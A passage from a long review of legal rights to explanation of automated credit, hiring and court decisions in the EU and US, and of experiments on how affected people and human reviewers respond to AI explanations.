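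Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the decision is based on the system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it covers fields such as recruitment. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, although the AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. By the same logic, *Dun & Bradstreet* may have narrowed Article 86 further, because the GDPR now clearly gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions.

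Article 86 also requires a less detailed explanation. An employer could tell a rejected candidate, "The system ranked your application, and a recruiter rejected everyone in the bottom half." That describes the role of the system and arguably the main element of the decision, but the candidate would still not know why she was ranked so low. Whether a court would accept this answer depends on how it interprets "clear and meaningful", and it could rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* to demand more.

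### Moving dates

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Member states had to write the credit directive into national law by 20 November 2025, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles. The wording and penalties can differ between countries.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to December 2027 at the latest, which led to the 2026 amendments to the Act. Article 86 is not one of the high-risk rules, but it depends on them because a person must first establish that the system is high-risk. A job applicant therefore cannot rely on the original date alone.

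The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. One would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Another would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. This could seriously affect someone like OQ, who asks for her data to dispute a loan refusal. *Dun & Bradstreet* treats contesting a decision as the main purpose of the right to information, so a company that called her request an abuse would be contradicting the Court.

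### Principal reasons in American credit law

The United States has required creditors to give reasons since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor must respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It may not merely say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

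Regulation B's official commentary is more precise about scoring than any of the European provisions. The reasons a creditor gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the creditor may not omit a principal reason because the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Read literally, this would have required Earnest to name the college default rate when that was a principal reason for refusing someone. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

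The commentary also describes two ways of choosing the principal reasons. A creditor may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants, and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. It may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results. The two comparisons can yield different reasons for the same refusal, and the creditor may use either. Both rely on a scorecard, in which each factor has its own points, and a model whose inputs interact may have no such points to compare.

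In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued guidance telling creditors that the duty to give specific reasons applies even when they use complex algorithms, and that having a model too opaque to explain is no excuse. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Creditors still owe specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. But it removed the clearest official statement that a lender must not use a model it cannot explain, and it makes the CFPB's attitude harder to predict.

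A refused applicant can sue for violations of the Act, including a failure to give proper reasons, and may recover damages. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can get a free copy of a credit report that contributed to the refusal and dispute errors in it. Neither statute requires the lender to reconsider her application after she corrects a mistake, though she can apply again.

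### Individual reasons without a test of group outcomes

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised liability for disparate impact. A lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral criterion that disproportionately excluded a protected group. Such a criterion was allowed only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that ended this liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a substitute for race or sex.

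With the group test gone, more depends on individual notices, which can still expose several kinds of wrong. An applicant may recognise that a reason rests on false data. If her lender cites insufficient income and she earns more than the people it approved, she has some evidence that the stated reason is false, and giving a false reason would itself violate the Act. A notice can also reveal an objectionable criterion. If Earnest had told applicants about the college variable, one of them might have taken the notice to a journalist or a state attorney general.

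None of this would show that the variable excluded Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Notices that cite a college's default rate establish only that the lender uses it. Measuring its effect requires comparing approval rates by race. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally forbid creditors to ask about an applicant's race, so even lenders that want to know it must usually estimate it. An applicant who obtained the comparison could no longer win under the federal credit Act with that evidence alone. She would need to show that the lender intended the result, but the principal reasons in her notice concern her file, not anyone's intentions.

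The explanation methods from the computer tests would help only a little. A counterfactual can expose a model that uses race directly, but not one that never receives race as an input, even though such a model can produce much of the same effect by using a college's default rate. The outcome statistics that Taylor favours are most informative in these cases, which are also where US credit law now gives them the least weight.

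Other laws fill part of the gap. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws, and a state attorney general settled with Earnest nine months before the federal rule. Protection against unintended discrimination therefore depends increasingly on the kind of loan and where the borrower lives.

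States have also begun to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions in general. California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on technology that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. People will be able to ask how the technology worked and how the business used its output in their case, and often to opt out. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in 2026 it began reconsidering its text.

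### A "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks a company can satisfy rules like these without helping the applicant. He calls this a regulatory fiction, meaning formal compliance with transparency requirements that has no substantive effect. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce lists of weights that help developers find faults in their models. These lists give a refused borrower little to act on, and the weights may not accurately reflect how the model works.

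Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons they can give to defend it. A Polish court that consults an expert witness must give its own reasons for its decision, rather than simply defer to the expert. Górski thinks a bank that relies on an external credit score should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connect them in an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can examine. He maintains that the existing right to explanation requires this if courts read it broadly. He cites European guidelines under which an organisation should say why it considers each category of data relevant, and notes that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification.

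After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company can no longer satisfy the GDPR by sending a formula, which resolves part of Górski's complaint. The rest is stronger, because a borrower may receive a short, clear and faithful explanation that her college's default rate lowered her score and still not be told why a lender should judge her by other people's defaults. Górski's reading of the law would require the lender to tell her.

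His evidence that current explanations fail is narrower than his conclusion. He cites studies in which lawyers did not know what to make of passages that a method had highlighted, or found explanations of tax decisions unlike anything in their normal work, and he adds his own experience with banks. These are trained professionals looking at unfamiliar output, not people who have been refused a loan. They may well do better than those borrowers would, but they were also judging formats that a bank need not use.

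The remedy also carries a risk. If a bank may keep its model closed and concentrate on a convincing argument for the result, it can defend a refusal on grounds that played no part in it. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications. He warns that the drafts can contain invented facts, and proposes constraining the models with logical rules written by experts. The tests of such models suggest that a justification can also contain only true facts and still omit the one that changed the decision. The Court's phrase "actually applied" guards against this. A lender should have to say what its system did with the applicant's data and defend doing it, and a convincing defence should not excuse a false account of what the system did.

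According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, an earlier paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), derived requirements for explanations from several fields of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. The researchers concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in estimating how reliable those explanations are.

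*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to study how legal experts assessed several kinds of explanation of an automated credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study predates *Dun & Bradstreet*, so they judged the explanations without the Court's account of what a person is owed. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their faithfulness, robustness and complexity match what the AI Act requires. A legal expert first had to translate the Act's language into those technical properties, and another lawyer might translate it differently. Until courts rule on particular explanations, a company that claims its method is compliant is predicting how they will rule.

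### From the right to the reply

Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to reconstruct it. For example, an employer that buys a hiring filter may know only that the filter rejected a candidate. The AI Act's logging requirements should help, provided the logs contain the information needed for an explanation and the employer can get them from its supplier.

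The published judgments are a poor guide to how often people receive a useful explanation. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the Court's ruling, and CK had to go back to court to enforce a decision she had already won. Few people would do that over a loan, let alone a €10 phone contract, so the cases that reach the Court come from unusually persistent claimants. They leave out people who received a useful explanation and had no reason to sue, as well as those who received a useless one and gave up. The credit directive's rules have applied for only about two weeks, so there is hardly any practice to assess yet. Much will depend on the contracts between lenders and their scoring agencies, which borrowers do not see.

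## Experiments with people who receive automated decisions

Rights to an explanation assume that people can use the explanation they receive. Researchers can test this by giving some people an explanation, withholding it from others, and comparing how they respond to the same decision. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, criticised most such studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. These studies measure whether an explanation makes a decision seem fairer, but not whether it helps anyone contest the decision.

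### Explained court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results.

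On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as is usual, people who received an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. The release gives no standard deviations, so readers cannot compare these effects with the ordinary differences between people.

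The two explanations had similar effects, although only one concerned the person's own case. Someone who learns how an AI system works in general may have reason to think it reliable, but learns little about whether its decision about her was right. The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a sense that the procedure was fair, and above all to feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This attribution is less certain than the effects of the explanations, because the researchers varied the explanations but not how respected people felt.

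Courts should treat people with respect in any case, and a litigant who drops a hopeless appeal saves time and money. But a person can feel respected even by a court that has made a mistake.

### Understanding or misplaced acceptance

A fall in appeals could mean that people without a good case realised it, or that people with a good case gave up. In a hypothetical example, one decision in ten is wrong, and people who get no explanation appeal 60% of both wrong and correct decisions.

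| | Appeal a correct decision | Appeal a wrong decision | Appeal overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation that brings understanding | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Explanation that brings only acceptance | 44% | 44% | 44% |

Both explanations reduce appeals to 44%. But of every 100 people who receive a wrong decision, 80 challenge it after the explanation that helps them understand it, and only 44 after the one that leads them to accept it. The Dublin results fit either pattern, because the release does not describe any of the rulings as wrong.

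To distinguish understanding from acceptance, researchers have to vary independently whether people receive an explanation and whether the decision is correct. The useful measure is how much an explanation increases $A_w-A_c$, where $A_w$ is the share of people who appeal a wrong decision and $A_c$ is the share who appeal a correct one. In the example, this difference rises from 0 to 40 percentage points if the explanation helps people understand the decision, and stays at 0 if it only leads them to accept it.

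It is easier to create a decision that is known to be wrong with loans than with court rulings, where people may disagree about the right result. Freiesleben and colleagues count an incorrect entry in an applicant's file as grounds for reversal, so an experimenter could plant one. A participant might receive a payslip for 36,000 and a refusal based on a recorded income of 30,000. Appealing would have to require some time or money, since otherwise participants would have reason to appeal every decision. The experimenter should also record whether the participant identifies the planted error in the appeal, because a person can challenge a wrong decision on grounds that no reviewer would accept.

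Two more groups would help. One would receive a polite text with no information about the decision, to measure how much of the effect comes from courtesy. The other would receive a plausible but false reason, like some of those Earnest's staff picked from their menu, to test whether false reasons discourage people from making justified appeals.

Some studies of people who *use* AI already vary whether the system is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which the AI's advice was sometimes wrong. Participants saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. Those who chose to do more research then said whether they thought the AI was wrong or they just needed more information. Asking applicants the same question would distinguish those who have spotted an error from those who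 are merely dissatisfied.

Plausible errors may be the hardest to notice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who used AI to help them report illegal online content. "Near misses" reduced people's accuracy the most, and "out-of-scope" errors reduced it the least. Presenting the AI's help in a different way, called evaluative AI, did not stop people from wanting to remove too much content when the AI applied a rule too broadly. The participants were judging content rather than receiving decisions about themselves. If refused applicants respond similarly, they would have the most trouble with false reasons that sound plausible, such as "insufficient income".

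### Explanation, oversight and the chance to appeal

In a 2023 experiment, Yurrita and several colleagues separated the effects of three safeguards that often come together. It forms a chapter of Yurrita's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). The 267 online participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Everyone saw what information the bank had requested. The researchers then varied the rest of the story at random:

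- **Explanation:** some participants also learned how much each factor had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** some read that the process was fully automated, and others that an employee checked any case in which the system had low confidence.
- **Appeal:** Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision maker, or could ask a different person to decide again using the original information.

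Participants rated whether Kim had received adequate information (informational fairness) and whether the process was fair, for instance consistent and open to correction (procedural fairness). Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for 22% of the variation that the other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.22). The chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness (partial eta squared = 0.14). Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

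Ratings of procedural fairness also predicted how fair people found the overall decision process more strongly than ratings of informational fairness did (a coefficient of 0.87 compared with 0.27). A bank that wants people to see its process as fair therefore has good reason to offer an appeal as well as an explanation, but less reason to expect much from having an employee check only the uncertain cases. However, 75 of the 267 participants used their comments to ask for more human involvement. A later study in the thesis found that human intervention can improve perceived fairness, and that it matters who the decision makers are, what kind of model they use and where the data come from.

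People doubted that Kim could express a view, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated this ability at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to send new information, and −0.65 with a new reviewer. The ratings may have stayed low partly because neither kind of appeal offered both new information and a new reviewer. Yurrita Semperena also cites an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer.

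The researchers expected the effect of an appeal on procedural fairness to depend on whether Kim had received an explanation, but found no sign that it did. This shows that an appeal can make a process seem fairer even to people who have not seen the reasons they would need to use it. It does not refute the CJEU's view that people need reasons to contest a decision, because nobody in the experiment had to write an appeal.

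Explanations can also make people more critical. In an earlier loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations raised informational fairness but led participants to question how the lender used certain factors. Yurrita and colleagues did not find this, and suggest it may be because they had removed gender from the list of factors. If so, people notice an objectionable factor, such as Earnest's college variable, when an explanation includes it.

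### What people say they need

Yurrita and colleagues later interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. The interviews concerned a system that Amsterdam had planned but had not started using by January 2024. After someone reported an address, the system would estimate the probability of an illegal rental, and officials would decide whether to investigate. Each interviewee read a letter, adapted to their own city, that accused them of renting illegally, gave them a first warning and mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750. They could object by telephone within six weeks. They then saw an information sheet on the system, including a SHAP-style feature attribution that gave "street code" a score of +3.87 and an anonymous report a score of +2.5.

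All of them wanted above all to know why the system had flagged them, but the attribution did not tell them what they needed. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed," and added, "Don't give me these numbers." They wanted a justification that told them which rule they had supposedly broken and what the evidence was. The attribution would be of little use to someone who has to prove that she never rented out her flat.

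What interviewees wanted to challenge depended partly on whether they imagined being guilty. Those who pictured having broken the rules would accept a well-supported warning, and those who had a licence could show it. Some questioned the system itself only when they imagined never having rented out their homes, because this is so hard to prove.

People who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to challenge the weights, the choice of data and the way the city had developed the system. In the loan experiment, however, explanations seemed to raise informational fairness most among people who knew little about AI. The two samples are different and the experiment's result is exploratory, but together the findings suggest that explanations may most reassure the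 people who are least able to use them.

The interviewees asked for officials they could talk to, reviewers who understood AI, and independent advisers with both legal and technical knowledge, much like those Vredenburgh and Huang and Grote propose. Several thought that challenging the system itself, rather than a single decision, would work only if many people did it together. Comparing cases would also let them see patterns in the system's mistakes.

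Participants also objected to doing the organisation's work for it. One thought that the AI should be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter." A few wanted compensation for the time they would spend clearing their names. Explanation rights tend to rely on the affected person to look for the error, and people may see that as unjust in itself.

A few interviewees admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, yet some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. The letter only referred them to an online register for such details. All 21 interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public might need more help.

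### Preferred, usable and revealing explanations

Before the loan experiment, the researchers asked 58 people to compare five explanations of a refused home loan. Participants picked two explanations for each of the first three questions below and one overall favourite. The figures are shares of all choices.

| Explanation | Easiest to understand | Easiest to act on | Best for contesting | Overall favourite |
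|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of factors by importance | 24% | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| Influence of each factor, as a number | 17% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Most similar past case | 16% | 9% | 15% | 14% |
| Counterfactual | 14% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Influence and counterfactual combined | 29% | 37% | 29% | 43% |

The combination came first on every question, perhaps simply because it contains the most information. Its lead was much smaller for contesting a decision than for overall preference. When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 named the factors or their weights, which a counterfactual on its own mostly leaves out.

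People like explicit instructions when they get advice about the future. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 165 online workers in the United States. In the credit part of the study, some participants compared pairs of explanations, and others imagined being the applicant and rated explanations one at a time. Those who compared pairs found directive explanations, which recommend particular actions, more actionable than counterfactuals, and counterfactuals more actionable than prototypes, which describe a typical case. Those who gave ratings scored directive explanations higher than counterfactuals for breaking an action into steps and for clarifying the reasons for the decision. This supports adding concrete steps to advice about how to qualify next time, at least if the aim is for applicants to feel able to act.

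One of the seven ratings comes close to measuring contestability. Participants rated whether the information lets the applicant identify and correct misunderstandings about her situation. Directive explanations scored higher than prototypes on this rating, but did not differ significantly from counterfactuals. However, participants did not have to find a misunderstanding themselves. Singh and colleagues stress that they measured perceived actionability and that it may not match what people manage to do.

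People can even prefer an explanation that discourages them from challenging a decision. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), two groups of 15 people judged explanations of the form "Even if you had asked for a much smaller loan, we would still have refused you." One group chose between a statement like this and a version that added another relevant factor, such as the applicant's credit score. For refused loans, they chose the fuller version as more useful 80% of the time. Each person judged 32 cases, so the evidence is weaker than if every choice had come from a different person.

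Aryal and Keane also cite psychological research in which "even if" statements weakened people's belief that one thing had caused another, reduced regret, and helped dissuade people from acting. An applicant who reads that she would have been refused anyway may therefore think an appeal is pointless. The added factor could counteract this by giving her something to check, but the study measured only which version people found more useful.

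People may prefer an explanation without understanding it better. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications with AI help generally understood the parts of the interface less well when it included counterfactuals. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but twelve complained that such explanations were hard to understand or gave no reasoning for the rules. One participant, who said the explanation had made deciding easy, was "not sure about their reliability".

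People may also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports interviews about this problem, in which participants saw three explanations of an AI system's score for an applicant called Alex. They then had to say what Alex could change to reach a certain score and predict a second applicant's score. Tasks like these can reveal misunderstandings that a question about satisfaction would not. For example, someone who learns that an extra 4,000 in income would have reversed one applicant's refusal might wrongly assume that it would reverse anyone's.

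### Imagined decisions and online samples

The Dublin participants did not lose a court case themselves, and the people who read about Kim were not refused a loan. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately used a fictional applicant because people tend to judge a process as fairer when it favours them. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but it removes the anger and worry that might lead a real applicant to appeal, or the exhaustion that might stop her. Participants did see the house loan as more serious than the holiday loan, and explanations and appeals had about the same effects for both, but both loans were still somebody else's. The researchers point to studies in which people's reactions in a laboratory predicted their behaviour elsewhere well, though making an appeal takes more work than intending to make one.

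Online participants may also not read the explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some people decided so quickly that the researchers suspected they had not taken the task seriously. Participants also missed an attention test inside the explanations, although the researchers admit they had hidden it too well. People spent about 46% less time on a decision when the AI agreed with their first choice, and the researchers wonder whether people study explanations in detail only when they disagree with the AI.

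A refused applicant who believes she deserved the loan might read her explanation much more carefully than a paid participant would, so experiments with paid participants could underestimate how well people find errors. They could also overestimate it, because participants have set aside time to read a short text, whereas a real applicant may leave the letter unopened or have a deadline to meet.

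Evidence from real cases would help to settle this, but organisations may not be collecting it. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review of AI in the justice system, which found that current performance measures cover efficiency but not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems. A court that received fewer appeals after it started explaining its rulings would appear successful by such a measure, even if the people who stopped appealing had good cases.

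## Experiments with reviewers, and on who is blamed

An applicant who contests an automated decision needs someone to review it, and EU law often lets her demand this. Many lenders and employers also have an employee check the model's output before the decision is final. An explanation might help the reviewer notice when the model is wrong. It might also change whom people blame if the reviewer misses the error.

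### Suspicion and accuracy

A helpful explanation would lead reviewers to override more of a model's wrong recommendations but no more of its right ones. An explanation that makes them more suspicious of every recommendation can increase errors. For example, a loan officer might review 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. If she overrides four of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones, 24 of her final decisions are wrong. If an explanation leads her to override 50% more of each, she corrects six mistakes but introduces 27, so 31 of her decisions are wrong.

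Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, looked for this difference in an experiment with 600 lay people. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. They saw an AI recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Eight recommendations were right. The other six were errors that followed gender stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

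One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words that reveal gender, such as "husband", or correlate with it, such as "dance". The highlights came from two real models that gave the same recommendations but relied on different words. The researchers kept both models simple so that the explanations would be faithful.

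Participants were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words. These differences could easily be due to chance, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports that the gendered words made people override 4.5 percentage points more often than the job-related words did, but the overrides were no more accurate. Among those who saw explanations, participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. Both good and bad overrides became more common as people's opinion of the model fell.

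The gendered words still made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. With the gendered words, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. The job-related words widened the gap. A regulator who compared only error rates by gender might conclude that the gendered words had helped reviewers find mistakes, when they had only shifted some mistakes from women to men.

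Earlier experiments had already given reason to doubt that explanations help. In a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who could not. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately, and that many studies found they made reliance worse. In some studies, people using AI with explanations did better than people working alone, but this may be only because they trusted a model that was usually right.

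### Bias through a college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested something close to Earnest's college variable. They had 350 lay people predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that listed the borrower's gender. Others saw the borrower's college instead, and the model marked down borrowers from women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a feature attribution as an explanation.

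Participants who saw gender in the explanation were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, while those who saw the college were not. Both explanations, however, led people to accept fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. A less troubling reading is that explanations can make reviewers' decisions less equal by helping them predict repayment. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid on time less often, and participants who followed the model more closely also became more accurate.

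The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule, which compares acceptance rates between groups. Some also learned which colleges mostly women attend. Without explanations, learning both facts made participants more aware of bias through the college but did not change how equally they treated men and women. With explanations, these disclosures made their decisions fairer. But participants also read that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, so they may have been obeying an instruction rather than finding individual mistakes.

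A more recent experiment seems to show a larger benefit. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher, and found that it shrank.

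The number of decisions also differed between the conditions, which matters because a gap between two small samples can be large by chance alone. The last column below gives the average gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race, which is about the average accuracy in the study.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap found, in percentage points | Gap expected by chance |
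|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the calculation suggests that these numbers account for most of the improvement. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in every condition, and the chart did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI.

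### Professional reviewers

Recruiters and bankers might do better than people recruited online. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

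About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had help from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had help from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. Everyone with AI help saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

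The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. It also led them to discriminate against Italians. They resisted both systems to some extent, and even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they resisted partly to act on their own preferences for a gender or nationality.

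Both groups with AI received explanations, so the experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed. However, explanations and an explicit warning were not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines.

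### When a human check protects a faulty system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the protection these policies promise. The policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and reduce the pressure on the vendors and policymakers responsible for it. A benefits agency could answer complaints about its model by pointing out that a caseworker approves every decision, even if the caseworkers almost never catch a mistake.

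The experiments support Green's first claim for routine checking, in which the reviewer has little more than the file and the model's output. They are weaker evidence about appeals, because an applicant who contests a refusal can bring a payslip that contradicts the lender's records, and none of these experiments gave reviewers anything comparable. His second claim is about how institutions behave, which experiments with individual reviewers cannot test.

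Of the obvious conditions for effective review (time, authority to override and independent information), independent information has the most evidence behind it. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, participants could see that a borrower's college had lowered their score, but they needed outside information to connect the college with gender.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, here usually over a debt. Reviewers checked seven requirements, such as whether the creditor could show that it owned the debt. Those with AI help were at least as accurate on all seven as those without it. The largest gain, about ten percentage points, was in judging whether the last payment was recent enough for the creditor to sue. When the AI was wrong, though, reviewers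 with its help tended to do slightly worse than those without it.

A reviewer can check the date of a payment against a document, but she can't look up whether an applicant will repay. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a similar idea from earlier research, that explanations affect how much people rely on a recommendation by making it easier to check. A lender might therefore help its reviewers more by linking each reason to the record behind it than by giving each reason a weight.

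Reviewers need the authority to override a recommendation, but that authority is clearly not enough. Every participant in the experiments on loans, parole and hiring could reject the AI's recommendation without persuading a manager. An employee whose bank measures how many cases she closes may find rejecting one much harder. None of these studies set out to test the effect of time, but in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations took over two minutes longer to finish than those without and were no more accurate. More time may be useful mainly when a reviewer has something to investigate.

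### The nearest human

A reviewer who cannot reliably catch errors may still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system by shifting blame to the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car.

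A loan officer who signs off on a model's refusals is in a similar position. An explanation could make it worse. If her screen listed the applicant's college as the main reason for a refusal, her employer can say that she saw the problem and approved the refusal anyway. This is plausible, but Elish studied prominent accidents, which don't show how often reviewers of ordinary loan or job decisions take the blame, or whether an explanation makes that more likely.

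Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can shift blame away from a system's developers, and that some of it may fall on the system itself. Following Scanlon, they describe blame as a response to the reasons for which someone acted. A system that appears to give its reasons may therefore seem like an agent that people can blame, especially if the explanation also makes it look capable.

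An explanation may also shift blame to the decision subject. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with 4,000 more in income. She then appears to understand the system and control the result, so a second refusal may look like her own failure. But she doesn't control the model or the threshold, and the lender chose which counterfactual to send her. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could deliberately encourage this impression of control.

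They write much less about the organisations and employees who use a system, noting mainly that these users may take on responsibility from developers because they are close to the harmful decision. Their remedies include preferring interpretable models, recording human choices from when a system is commissioned, and introducing binding regulation.

### Does an explanation change who gets the blame?

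Three of the same researchers then tested part of this argument. In the experiments that Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, report, 1,153 lay people read about Taylor, whom an AI system had treated badly. In the first study it rejected her job application. In the other two it classed her as a non-critical patient at a hospital, where she waited eight hours and then either received medication or died. (In some versions of the last study, Taylor was an African American patient of unspecified gender.)

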